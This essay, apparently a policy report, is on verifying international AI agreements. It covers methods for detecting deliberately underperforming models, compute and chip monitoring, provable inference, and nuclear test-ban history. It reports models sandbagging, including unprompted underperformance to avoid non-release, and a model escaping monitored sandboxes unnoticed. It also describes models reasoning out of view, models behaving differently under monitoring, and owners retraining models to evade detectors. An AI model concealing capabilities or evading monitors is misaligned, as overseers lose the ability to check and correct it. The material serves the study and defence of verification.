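Researchers often summarise a detector's performance as its AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen concealing case a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) found that a text-based detector's AUC fell from 0.978 to 0.560 against a developer who adapted to it. The study used small models and a simple detector,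 so a better detector might be harder to evade. But a high AUC against a model that nobody has adapted to evade detection is weak evidence that the detector would catch a determined owner.

### What activations add

An inspector with access to a model's activations can see some of the computation behind an answer. The usual tool is a probe, a simple formula that turns the activations into a score. Researchers fit the formula to examples they already know how to classify, such as honest and dishonest statements, then apply it to new answers.

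Probes gave the blue team its best evidence against Cedar in the first phase of the auditing game. The probes' deception scores were raised on many of the tests, but the team wasn't sure what the scores measured and gave them little weight. It had some reason for doubt, because Baobab's double negatives also set off the probes. The probes didn't work on Oak.

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapts a method from criminal investigations. An examiner shows a suspect a true detail of the crime among plausible false ones and checks for a stronger response to the true one. Dingeto does the same with multiple-choice questions. The method first takes questions that a model answers correctly and calculates w, the average difference between its activations at the right option and at the wrong ones. For a new question, each option j gets the score

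rⱼ = xⱼ · w,

where xⱼ is the list of activations at that option. The suspicion score is

D = (highest r) − (r of the option the model chose).

Suppose the four options score 0.2, 1.9, 0.1 and 0.4. D is 0 if the model chooses the second option and 1.7 if it chooses the first. The larger value suggests that the model recognised the second option as correct but gave a different answer. When a model doesn't know the answer, the four scores tend to be close together, so D stays small whichever option it picks.

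In tests on eight models instructed to answer falsely, the highest-scoring option was the correct one 70–87% of the time, compared with 28–40% for questions whose answers the models didn't know. Dingeto used D to separate hidden answers from unknown ones, with an AUC of 0.72 for a model trained to sandbag and 0.89 for a password-locked one. The method could also distinguish hidden knowledge from knowledge suppressed by unlearning, although further training can restore some of the suppressed knowledge.

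This method is more useful to an inspector than a general lie detector, because it identifies the concealed answer. But the inspector needs the model's earlier weights to calibrate D, and a cheating owner could withhold them or supply altered ones. The method also works best when the possible answers are known, which they aren't in a long attempt to break into a network. A developer can defeat it by training the model to disguise its recognition.

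Probes are also less reliable on models and data unlike those they were trained on. Soopal and colleagues' probes flagged 99% of the answers from harmlessly fine-tuned models, which means they had learned to detect fine-tuning. When the researchers added harmless fine-tuned models to the training examples, the probes met their standard on only one of five new training runs, or two of five with a wider range of harmless examples. In EleutherAI's *Aletheia Retrospective*, which reviews a lie-detection contest, all five probes gave reversed signals on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

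Other kinds of detectors have the same weakness. In work published on Anthropic's alignment blog, researchers fine-tuned models to answer whether they had just lied. The models' answers reached an AUC of 0.95 for the kinds of lies used in training but only about 0.70 to 0.75 for other kinds. An inspector can't know in advance whether a model that conceals a capability will resemble the training examples.

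### Adding noise to the weights

Small random changes to a model's weights normally make it slightly worse. If the model is holding back, the changes may disrupt the holding back before they damage the ability, and the score goes up. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, measured this with the ratio

φ = best score with noise / score without noise.

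A model that scores 20% normally and 50% with the right amount of noise has a φ of 2.5. The table gives some of the results.

| Model and test | Why the model did badly | φ when performing normally | φ when holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, school science | Instructions | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama-3-8B, hazardous knowledge | Instructions | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Mistral-7B, hazardous knowledge | Password lock | 1.01 | 3.12 |
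| Mistral Large, school mathematics | A note that good results would prevent its release | 1.08 | 1.52 |

A program that used φ to separate the two groups was right 96.2% of the time, including on kinds of models it hadn't seen. The method needs no examples of sandbagging or knowledge of the subject. The inspector needs permission only to change the weights, not to read them, so an owner would reveal less than with most other methods that examine more than the model's answers.

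Taylor and colleagues got much weaker results when they tried the method on Cedar and Oak after the game. The average φ was 1.09 on tasks where the models held back and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well. Scores usually rose somewhat in both cases, and individual results varied by more than the difference between the averages, so an inspector couldn't have told what caused any single rise. Noise seems to disrupt an instruction to do badly more easily than it disrupts some trained habits, though the Mistral-7B result shows that it can also disrupt a password lock.

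The method also requires many runs of the same test. Tice and colleagues tried 101 noise levels five times each, for a total of about 500 runs. That is practical for multiple-choice questions, but a model can take hours to complete one hacking test.

### Where fine-tuning falls short

Fine-tuning gave the best results in the auditing game, but the demonstrations sometimes had to match the hidden task. Training Cedar on one subject improved its performance on others, because it had been holding back across subjects. Oak improved on the hacking challenges only when its training included one of them. An inspector looking for narrowly concealed knowledge of biological weapons might therefore need a correct demonstration of that subject, which few governments would want to write down or give to a foreign laboratory.

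Training may also have to take place under the same conditions as the test to reveal a concealed capability. Soopal and colleagues trained small models to fail mathematics problems only when the prompt showed that an audit was under way. They then fine-tuned one on 50 correct solutions without that cue, and its score during audits fell from 4% to 1%. In an earlier trial with only 25 questions, training that included the cue recovered 20 points. So inspectors should reproduce the test conditions during training, but even then they may not know which detail of those conditions matters.

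For open-ended work such as research, there may be no perfect demonstration for a model to copy. Inspectors could use reinforcement learning if they can judge which attempts are good, but a model that fails every time would earn no rewards to learn from. A model might also do well during training and hold back on other tasks. Another common method, training a model to stop refusing requests, restored no capabilities in Cedar or Oak because neither had been refusing.

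### Looking for the mechanism inside

Interpretability research tries to explain what a model's activations represent. One of its tools, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that breaks activations down into features, each ideally representing one recognisable idea. Taylor and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to Cedar and Oak after the game and found active features related to programming errors, hedging and refusal.

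These features would be weak evidence of concealment for an inspector, because ordinary Llama 3.3 also had a strongly active feature for refusing unethical requests during tests where it refused nothing. The researchers couldn't agree on how much the tool would have helped the blue team. They also knew which models were locked when they studied them, which makes it easier to see meaning in a list of features.

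*Introspection Adapters* (2026) tests an add-on meant to get models to report behaviours they learned in training. With the add-on, Cedar and Oak, two models trained by AISI, said more often than the comparison models that they were sandbagging. But the researchers had no harmless version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama to compare them with, so they couldn't rule out that the add-on was responding to some other feature of their training.

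Most of this field is at an early stage. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), earlier research on sandbagging mainly studied visible behaviour and how to recover the lost performance. A better understanding of how sandbagging works inside a model could eventually help inspectors tell whether the model is hiding a capability or lacks it, without guessing what triggers the sandbagging. For now, no method of examining a model's internals is reliable enough to show by itself that the model isn't hiding a capability.

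### Signs of concealment in frontier models

The locked models in these experiments reacted to a cue that researchers had chosen. A frontier model may be able to recognise a test from ordinary details, such as an artificial company network or a question that resembles a published benchmark. Evaluation gaming means recognising a test and behaving differently because of it. In *Loss of Oversight*, a summary of an AISI report based on interviews with 25 experts, Taylor (2026) writes that evaluation gaming already threatens the validity of some audits of how models behave.

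Suppose a model can do a task 80% of the time but deliberately fails whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 99% of tests, it will succeed in 0.8% of them, and an inspector who runs 300 has about a 91% chance of seeing at least one success. If it recognises 99.9%, that chance falls to about 21%, although the model is just as capable. Making tests look more like real use can therefore help more than running more of them.

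Until recently, inspectors could also hope that a model's written reasoning would reveal a plan to underperform. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warns that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected in May.

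凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any reasoning, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the comparison solved problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though this is still hard for them to sustain over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in normal use.

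Deciding to get a question wrong takes far less thought than solving a 40-minute mathematics problem. A model that can do this much reasoning without writing it down could probably underperform on purpose without leaving a sign in its text, so an inspector who finds nothing suspicious there learns less than they would have a year ago.

Watching a model's actions has limits too. AISI asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that restrict what a program can do, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI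 also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored.

These results show that models can conceal capabilities, but there is much less evidence that they do so of their own accord. *White Box Control at UK AISI* reports that AISI checked some of its real test runs in 2025 and found no overt signs of sandbagging. According to the law firm CMS in *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a later AISI report found that models could sandbag when prompted to, but that there was no evidence yet of spontaneous attempts.

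Some experiments come closer to spontaneous sandbagging. Tice and colleagues describe one in which models looking through files for a mathematics test could find a developer's note that a high score would prevent their release. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1 then did worse, although nobody had told them to. The situation was artificial and these models are now old, but a model under a capability limit would be in a similar position, since a high score really would prevent its release. The absence of overt signs in 2025 is also only moderately reassuring, since Cedar showed none either.

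### When the model conceals and when its owner does

If a model conceals a capability by itself, a company that believes the model is within the limit has good reason to help find it. The company can give inspectors the model's earlier weights and training records, and let them fine-tune the model. The same applies when nobody intended concealment, for example when refusal training or failed unlearning has left an ability that ordinary tests don't reach. The company can also keep some detectors out of training, so that the model doesn't accidentally learn to evade them. Under a similar rule, the red team in the auditing game couldn't train its models against detectors that read activations.

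An owner who hides a capability on purpose can try every published detector on the model before the inspection and retrain the model until it passes. In experiments by Soopal and colleagues, each retraining took less than four minutes on one machine. Retraining a larger model would take longer but, like other fine-tuning, would leave little physical trace. The owner can also withhold the earlier weights or refuse to let inspectors fine-tune the model, and claim to be protecting trade secrets.

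Inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, use new methods that the owner hasn't been able to rehearse against, and insist on fine-tuning a copy of the model with their own demonstrations. They might also learn of a deliberate lock from employees. A lock is useful only if somebody can open it, so at least a few employees have to know about it, and any of them could tell the inspectors. If the model conceals a capability by itself, no employee knows about it.

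An owner who refused to allow fine-tuning would deny inspectors the most effective method in the auditing game, though the refusal wouldn't prove cheating. An agreement could therefore treat a refusal as an anomaly that the owner has to explain, as nuclear inspectors treat a broken seal. An owner who found these conditions too risky could submit a weaker model for testing and use the stronger one elsewhere, unless inspectors could confirm which model the owner's chips were running.

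## Whether chips can be monitored without exposing secrets

An inspector standing beside a running AI chip can't tell whether it is training a model, answering a customer or forecasting the weather. To find out, the inspector needs the owner's records or an instrument that measures the chip's activity, and either could expose weights, training methods or customers' conversations. Monitoring methods differ in how close they come to Coe and Vaynman's ideal of an inspection that reveals only whether a state is cheating.

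Several monitoring methods begin with a commitment, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. Changing one bit of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. A common type is 32 bytes long, however large the file is. An owner can therefore give inspectors the fingerprint of 200 gigabytes of weights without giving them the weights. If the owner later loads the file onto a computer that both sides trust, the computer can confirm that it is the same file. The commitment stops the owner from changing the declaration afterwards, but it doesn't show that the declaration was true.

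### Re-running a sample of the work

In recomputation, the data centre logs each piece of work, including its input, code, weights and output, and sends inspectors a cryptographic commitment to each entry as the work happens. Later, the inspectors pick entries at random, and a computer that both sides trust repeats the work and compares the results.

If 1% of a log's entries are false, 300 random checks will find at least one about 95% of the time, whether the log has ten thousand entries or ten billion. If only one entry in 10,000 is false, 300 checks will find one only 3% of the time. Sampling is therefore much better at exposing a false account of a long training run than at exposing a single forbidden conversation.

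An honest owner can fail the comparison because chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which the chip rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. In a language model, a difference like this can change one word, which then changes the rest of the answer. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes a prototype by Roy Rinberg of Harvard that overcomes this problem.

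How closely the results have to match depends on what the inspectors want to rule out. Any part of the output that recomputation can't account for could carry undeclared data. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that, to slow training substantially, recomputation would have to reduce the capacity for sending such data to below 0.01% of the output. A data centre that sends out a gigabyte of answers could then hide at most 100 kilobytes in them.

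The same essay describes two acceptable alternatives. Inspectors could account for more than 95% of a machine's computation by requiring proof of the work it has done or of what its memory holds, or they could wipe its memory every few minutes. A training run must carry its adjusted weights from each step to the next, so a wipe would erase a hidden run's progress unless the owner had saved it elsewhere. According to the essay, no known prototype meets any of the three thresholds.

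Recomputation gives strong evidence, but the computer that does it needs the owner's data and usually the weights. Baker and colleagues' list of what still has to be built therefore includes small clusters that both sides can physically guard.

### Reports that a chip signs

Some chips have a feature called confidential computing, which lets them produce evidence about their own work. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key. When a job starts, protected circuits calculate a fingerprint of the software and the model, and sign it with the key. The inspector checks the signature with a public key from the manufacturer and compares the fingerprint with the declared one. The chip also encrypts the data it works on, so the inspector learns which program and model the chip loaded without seeing either.

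Baker and colleagues think that features built into chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any technical method. Simple versions are already on sale. But *AViD Workshop 2026* points out that they are not yet practical for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes, and give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks.

The second weakness matters most between rival states, because the party under inspection keeps the chips in its own building. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract a chip's key and use it to report a false location. The same key could sign other false reports. Inspectors also have to trust the manufacturer, which would be difficult for a Chinese inspector relying on a chip from Nvidia, an American company, or for an American inspector relying on a Chinese chip.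 Sealed enclosures that record any attempt to open them could help, as seals do at nuclear sites.

### What passes between the chips

Chips that train a model together have to exchange updates for all its weights. For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, one exchange is 200 gigabytes, which takes four seconds over a link of 400 gigabits per second and 27 minutes over a link of one gigabit per second. Generating text for customers takes far less traffic, since a word is only a few bytes. Inspectors could therefore allow fast links inside small groups of chips, each group large enough to run one model, and only slow links between the groups.

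A limit like this exposes almost nothing, because an inspector can examine cables and switches without reading the data. It would hinder ordinary large training runs but do less against newer training methods that exchange updates rarely. It also wouldn't prevent fine-tuning on eight chips, which fit inside one group. MIRI would prefer chips designed so that they can't train models at all. Chips specialised for running models are already sold, but MIRI thinks a determined state might be able to train on them anyway.

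Inspectors could learn more by reading the traffic with a network tap, a device that intercepts data on its way between chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a way to do this without giving inspectors the traffic itself. The owner stores the data, and the inspectors receive only cryptographic commitments to it. Later the inspectors demand a random part of the data, which the owner must feed into a closed evaluation computer. The computer checks it and outputs only a result in a form agreed in advance, which could be as little as "matches the declaration" or "does not match".

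The inspectors then learn one fact about each sample. Both sides have to be sure that the evaluation computer can't leak anything else and that no traffic bypasses the taps. Baker and colleagues say engineers could add some taps to existing chips, but the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware around the chips. Researchers still need a reliable way to conclude from the traffic that a cluster did only the declared work.

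### What a current probe can detect

A current probe is a coil that clamps around a power cable and picks up the magnetic field of the current. The inspector owns it, so the readings don't pass through software that the chip's owner could alter.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran 17 open-weight models or did one of 25 other kinds of work. A program trained on these recordings distinguished training, running a model and other computing with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. It identified training mainly by the distinct electrical pattern produced when the chip updates the model's weights in each step.

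Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training, each of which slowed it by at least 28%. After learning from examples of the other disguises, the program caught three of them at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth 48–88% of the time, depending on the model, and at least 98% of the time after they added a rule aimed at it.

A probe that is 97% accurate on each five-second reading would still make about 500 mistakes per chip per day, because a day contains 17,280 such readings. An inspector needs a rule that combines many readings, and a way to recognise disguises nobody has thought of yet.

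*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector fitted only to permitted work. The inspector first records the chip doing everything the owner has declared, including standing idle. A program then scores each new five-second window by how much it differs from these recordings, and raises an alarm when at least three of five consecutive windows exceed a threshold. When the chip was generating text, 0.6% of permitted windows exceeded the threshold. If these errors were independent, permitted work would set off the alarm in only about two in a million groups of five windows. In practice, neighbouring windows resemble each other, so false alarms are more common.

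Kimpson recorded the current drawn by one H200 chip for 23.4 hours. A check based on the current flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways, though it had learned from no examples of training. Running continuously, it found all 188 episodes of hidden training in a day of recordings. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began, and the median delay for the rest was 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

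These are the best published results for a monitor of this kind, but they come from one chip and a model with 168 million weights, about a six-hundredth of the 100-billion-weight example. The disguises also didn't adapt to the detector. The false-alarm rate is particularly uncertain because the chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of the 8.8 hours. Kimpson calculates that the rate while the chip is running a model could be as high as 6.3 an hour. Even at one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a data centre with 10,000 chips would have about 27,000 a day.

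The monitor's accuracy depends heavily on its reference recording. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the monitor raised an alarm during 99.97% of ordinary idle time, a mistake inspectors would soon notice. A corrupt reference is more dangerous. If the owner trains a model while inspectors are recording, the monitor can learn to accept hidden training and still raise no alarm on permitted work. Kimpson concludes that inspectors should control the recording and spread it over several sessions. With a reference recorded over a few minutes of a single day, the monitor flagged 29% of ordinary text generation on other days. Inspectors should also test the monitor regularly with training that closely resembles what a cheating owner would run.

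An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during harmless but undeclared computing. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards. An owner who runs a few steady jobs would have fewer alarms to explain than a cloud company whose customers often run new ones.

### Why electricity use doesn't settle how much computing took place

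A power meter could instead help check a limit on total computing, since every operation uses energy. The difficulty is that the energy per operation isn't fixed. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, work out how much room this leaves. Let C be the declared number of operations, and let the energy for each lie somewhere between r_low and r_high. If a hidden operation needs at least r_hidden, the energy reading leaves room for at most

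((r_high − r_low) × C + ΔE) / r_hidden

hidden operations, where ΔE is the uncertainty about cooling and other overheads.

Suppose a chip's operator declares 100 operations that each use between 1.0 and 1.4 units of energy, a hidden operation uses at least 0.8 units, and the overheads are known exactly. Up to 0.4 × 100/0.8 = 50 hidden operations could then go undetected in a reading of the chip's total energy use. If inspectors can narrow the range to between 1.0 and 1.05, that limit falls to about six. The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free, which may lower the limit further.

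From measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that a cheat could hide at most 1.16 times the work the chip could do at full capacity using its declared type of arithmetic. The figure can exceed 1 because other types of arithmetic run faster. This bound resolves every uncertainty in the cheat's favor, but a specific schedule they worked out from the measurements still hid 0.41 times that capacity. When inspectors could re-run the declared work and knew more about how the chip was operating, the bound fell to 0.059.

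For a data centre that could do 10²⁶ operations during an agreement's reporting period, these bounds correspond to 1.16 × 10²⁶ and 5.9 × 10²⁴ hidden operations. The power meter alone would therefore be of little use in checking a limit of 10²⁵. Combined with recomputation, it could rule out a hidden run of that size, but not one of 10²⁴, the threshold at which MIRI's draft treaty would begin banning training.

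Electrical sensors can also leak secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks in which researchers recovered a network's design, and even its weights, from a chip's physical emissions. But Gargiulo and Kulp's detector worked almost as well with 256 times fewer measurements per second. Inspectors who recorded at that lower rate would probably collect less that a spy could use. FAR.AI's workshop account likewise describes the coarseness of such sensors as an advantage in international agreements, where owners worry most about leaks.

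### Proving which model answered

A cryptographic proof lets somebody check a computation without repeating it. Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a provider claims that A × B = C. A checker can pick a random list of numbers r, calculate A × (B × r) and compare it with C × r. For example, let

A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (2 0; 1 5) and C = (4 10; 10 20),

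where a semicolon separates rows. With r = (1, 3), both calculations give (34, 70). If the provider had written 11 instead of 10 in the first row of C, the second calculation would have given (37, 70), which exposes the error. For tables 10,000 numbers wide, the full product takes 10¹² multiplications and this check takes 3 × 10⁸.

This simple check requires the checker to have A and B. A zero-knowledge proof adds cryptography that gives the checker similar confidence without revealing A or B. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents one such system, FlashProve, which the company built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare and released on 2 November.

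The provider publishes a commitment to one exact set of weights. For each request, it can prove that those weights generated the answer, and anyone with the commitment can check the proof without seeing the weights. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested this system, FlashProve, on a public version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with four-bit weights. The model has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the main drawbacks.

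| Task | Cost |
|---|---|
| Commit to the weights | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Produce proofs | About 9 seconds per 1,000 tokens on one H100 |
| Download the evidence | 6.5 MB once, then about 19 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Check one proof | About 17 seconds on an ordinary processor |

According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve is faster because it handles 24 requests at once, with each batch taking almost four minutes. But a proof still takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, so no provider would prove every answer.

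Inspectors could ask for proofs of a random sample of answers instead. If proving an answer takes 80 times as much computation as producing it, proving one answer in a thousand adds 8% to the total computation. FlashProve works on answers the model has already given, so a provider could commit to all of them before learning which the inspectors will pick. If the provider had used a different model for 1% of the answers, inspectors who asked for 300 proofs would catch this about 95% of the time, as with recomputation.

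Anthropic calls the release "intermediate progress". The system handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, which is enough for a short conversation but not for an agent that works on a network intrusion for hours. Anthropic wrote machine-checked proofs of the main security guarantees, partly because Claude helped build the system and Claude's choices can be hard to audit. Pogorelec notes that Anthropic doesn't promise that the technical paper, the machine-checked version and the running code all match, so somebody has to compare them by hand.

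Training is harder to prove than a single answer because it involves far more computation. At FAR.AI's workshop, groups from the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab discussed proofs of how much computing a training run used, which FlashProve doesn't cover.

### Testing a model that stays private

When inspectors test a model, the developer doesn't want to give away the weights, and the inspectors may not want to give away their questions, which could be classified or could help the developer train a model to pass. At the workshop, Koen van der Veen of OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software, presented an approach that lets each side keep its information private.

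The two sides could use a jointly guarded site or chips with strong confidential computing. They would first inspect and approve every program that will run there. The developer would load the encrypted weights, and the inspectors would load the test. The site would check the fingerprint of the weights, run the test, release the agreed result and erase everything else. MIRI stresses that the fingerprint must match that of the model in training or in use, because a developer could otherwise bring a weaker model to the test.

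The result reveals very little if the site releases only a score. A whole-number percentage has 101 possible values, so it contains at most 6.7 bits of information, while 200 gigabytes of weights contain 1.6 trillion bits. But a score is often not enough to verify a capability limit. Inspectors may need to read a failed intrusion attempt to find out whether the model lacked the skill or the tools, and the strongest check for a concealed capability is to fine-tune a copy. This could take place inside the site, with the altered copy erased afterwards. Transcripts are harder to protect, because they show how the model reasons and a rival could use them for distillation. The two sides might let a few inspectors read them on site and take nothing away.

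MIRI expects minimal versions of these techniques soon but doubts that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state. A jointly guarded site avoids part of that problem, because neither side controls the machines alone. But the site would need enough chips to run the largest models, and each side would have to bring its most valuable weights into a building where the other side's staff work.

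### From declared training to a model in use

Suppose an agreement forbids models that can break into a company network unaided, and a developer trains a new model on 10,000 declared chips for 29 days. Before training starts, the developer commits to the initial weights, the code and the training data. During the run, it commits to a snapshot of the weights every ten minutes, which divides the training into 4,176 segments.

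The inspectors choose 30 segments at random and have the trusted site re-run them. This takes 50,000 chip-hours, or about four days on 500 chips. If a tenth of the segments are false, the inspectors have a 96% chance of finding at least one. If only one in a hundred is false, the chance is 26%, so they may want to check more segments. Electrical current probes on all 10,000 chips check for work that isn't in the log.

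A model can exceed the limit even if the records are true. It may have learned to find security flaws from ordinary programming data, or its initial weights may come from an undeclared model that already had the skill. Re-running the segments can't reveal either problem, so inspectors would have to examine the history of the initial weights and test the trained model. They would still have to search for chips outside the declared data centre.

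When training ends, the developer takes the last snapshot to the test site. If its fingerprint matches the final entry in the log, the inspectors know they are testing the model whose training they checked. They try to make it break into simulated networks, then fine-tune a copy and try again. If neither version breaks in, the site certifies the fingerprint. The certificate records that these weights failed those tests with those tools, but the model could still be concealing the capability.

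The developer then offers the model to customers and publishes a commitment for provable inference. But providers often compress a model before using it, for example by storing each weight in four bits, as in the FlashProve test. This changes the weights, so the fingerprint no longer matches the certificate. The inspectors should test the compressed version, or re-run the compression and check that it hasn't changed the results. The site can calculate the provable-inference commitment from the same file, so that the developer can't attach the certificate to another model.

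From then on, sampled proofs show that customers are getting answers from the certified weights, but not what tools the provider has connected to the model, how long it lets the model reason, or what the provider's other chips are doing. A provider could serve the approved model to every customer and run a forbidden one elsewhere in the same building. Current probes could detect the forbidden model if its activity looked different from the declared work, but Kimpson tested them on training hidden beside permitted work, not on one language model running in place of another. Recomputation and memory checks would suit this case better once they are ready. If a customer fine-tunes the approved model, the weights change again and the new version needs its own test.

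A developer needs to defeat only one of these checks to cheat. Suppose inspectors catch false training records 96% of the time and substituted models 95% of the time, but find a concealed capability only half the time. A developer whose model has a concealed, forbidden capability can then keep honest records, serve the model it submitted, and still have a 50% chance of approval. Better proofs of what the chips are running would not lower that chance.

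## How much certainty an agreement needs

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. One of their main disputes was how many inspections to allow on Soviet territory each year. The Soviets offered three, and the Americans asked for seven. They wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors because seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Daley opens his essay on AI verification with this dispute because neither number followed from the seismology.

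The gap had been shrinking for years. In 1958 technical experts expected perhaps 100 inspection requests a year, according to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*. TIME's *world test ban chronology* lists an American proposal of 20 in August 1960. By the end of 1962 Washington was asking for eight to ten, as Kennedy (1963) confirmed in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*. In April 1963 a press report, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, put the latest Western offer at about 30 inspections over seven years, slightly more than four a year.

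That was only about one a year more than Moscow had offered, but in July Khrushchev told the American and British envoys that he would permit no inspections at all, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The treaty the three countries signed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where they were hardest to verify.

### What three or seven inspections could find

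The United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed about whether science should set the number of inspections. In 1960 the United States refused a quota based on a purely political decision. Khrushchev considered inspections unnecessary and offered two or three only for the sake of an agreement. In January 1963 one of his negotiators complained that the Americans still tied the number to how many tremors they couldn't identify, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*.

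Kennedy's advisers drew different conclusions from similar data. At a meeting on 18 February, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara accepted an estimate of about 60 suspicious events a year and thought six inspections, or eight to ten, would be enough to rule out a significant test. But CIA director John McCone argued, in a paper attached to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963), that the Soviets could carry out a useful series of tests without danger of detection.

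Smith, in *Memorandum from Col. Smith to Gen. Taylor, February 18*, used a formula that McNamara had suggested:

P = P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄.

P₁ is the chance that instruments detect a test, P₂ that inspectors distinguish it from other tremors, P₃ that the area they search includes the test site, and P₄ that they find the evidence there. Smith calculated that five inspections a year would have a 1 in 100 chance of discovering a violation under fairly conservative assumptions, and that six would have a 3 in 100 chance under fairly liberal ones.

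A simplified calculation shows why the advisers could disagree so widely. Suppose four of the year's suspicious events are actually tests and inspectors choose events at random. William Foster, who ran the US arms control agency, thought intelligence might rule out as many as half of the unidentified events, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963). The table gives the chance that inspectors would expose at least one test.

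| Assumptions | Three inspections | Seven inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 60 events, and inspectors always find the evidence | 19% | 40% |
| Intelligence eliminates 30 earthquakes first | 36% | 68% |
| 60 events, and inspectors find the evidence one time in four | 5% | 11% |

Going from three inspections to seven roughly doubles the chance, while changing the assumptions can multiply it by six or seven.

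*The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (Gallagher, 1990) is a history of disputes like this one. As Daley summarises it, technical evidence limits the plausible range, because instruments have detection limits and false alarms have measurable rates, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. They can also exploit real uncertainty. For example, a state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a very large cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed this would be easy and concluded no ban was verifiable, while supporters pointed out how hard it would be to dig the cavity unnoticed.

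### How much detection deters a cheat

Parshall cites a rule that connects the detection probability to what is at stake. A rational party cheats only if

p × F < (1 − p) × G,

where p is the chance of being caught, F is the penalty and G is the gain from cheating successfully. Inspectors therefore need p to be at least G/(G + F). If the penalty is three times the gain, a 25% chance of detection is enough. If the gain is nine times the penalty, they need 90%.

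Nobody can measure G for a forbidden AI model. A government that expects rivals to catch up within months will estimate a low G. One that expects the first superhuman system to give its owner a permanent advantage will estimate a G so high that even a high probability of detection would not be enough. The two governments could agree on every technical fact about the monitoring and still disagree about whether it is adequate.

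### How doubt turns into demands for access

Daley argues that an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare every large training run in advance could get caught in a loop. The loop begins with Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, in which access that reassures one side exposes the other. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Inspectors can meet that standard only with more access, which worsens the fear of spying.

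A long series of harmless-looking compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. A rival could also store the reports and study them again with next year's AI, so governments have to judge the risk of sharing data by what future tools might extract from it.

The test-ban talks support only part of this argument. Khrushchev held that more than three inspections would amount to spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, and Kennedy's promise of reasonable security measures for the inspectors' journeys didn't change his mind. But the United States asked for fewer inspections as the talks went on, partly because seismology improved, so better instruments don't always lead to demands for more access. The talks also failed when the two sides were closest on the number of inspections, which suggests that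 the number was not the only obstacle.

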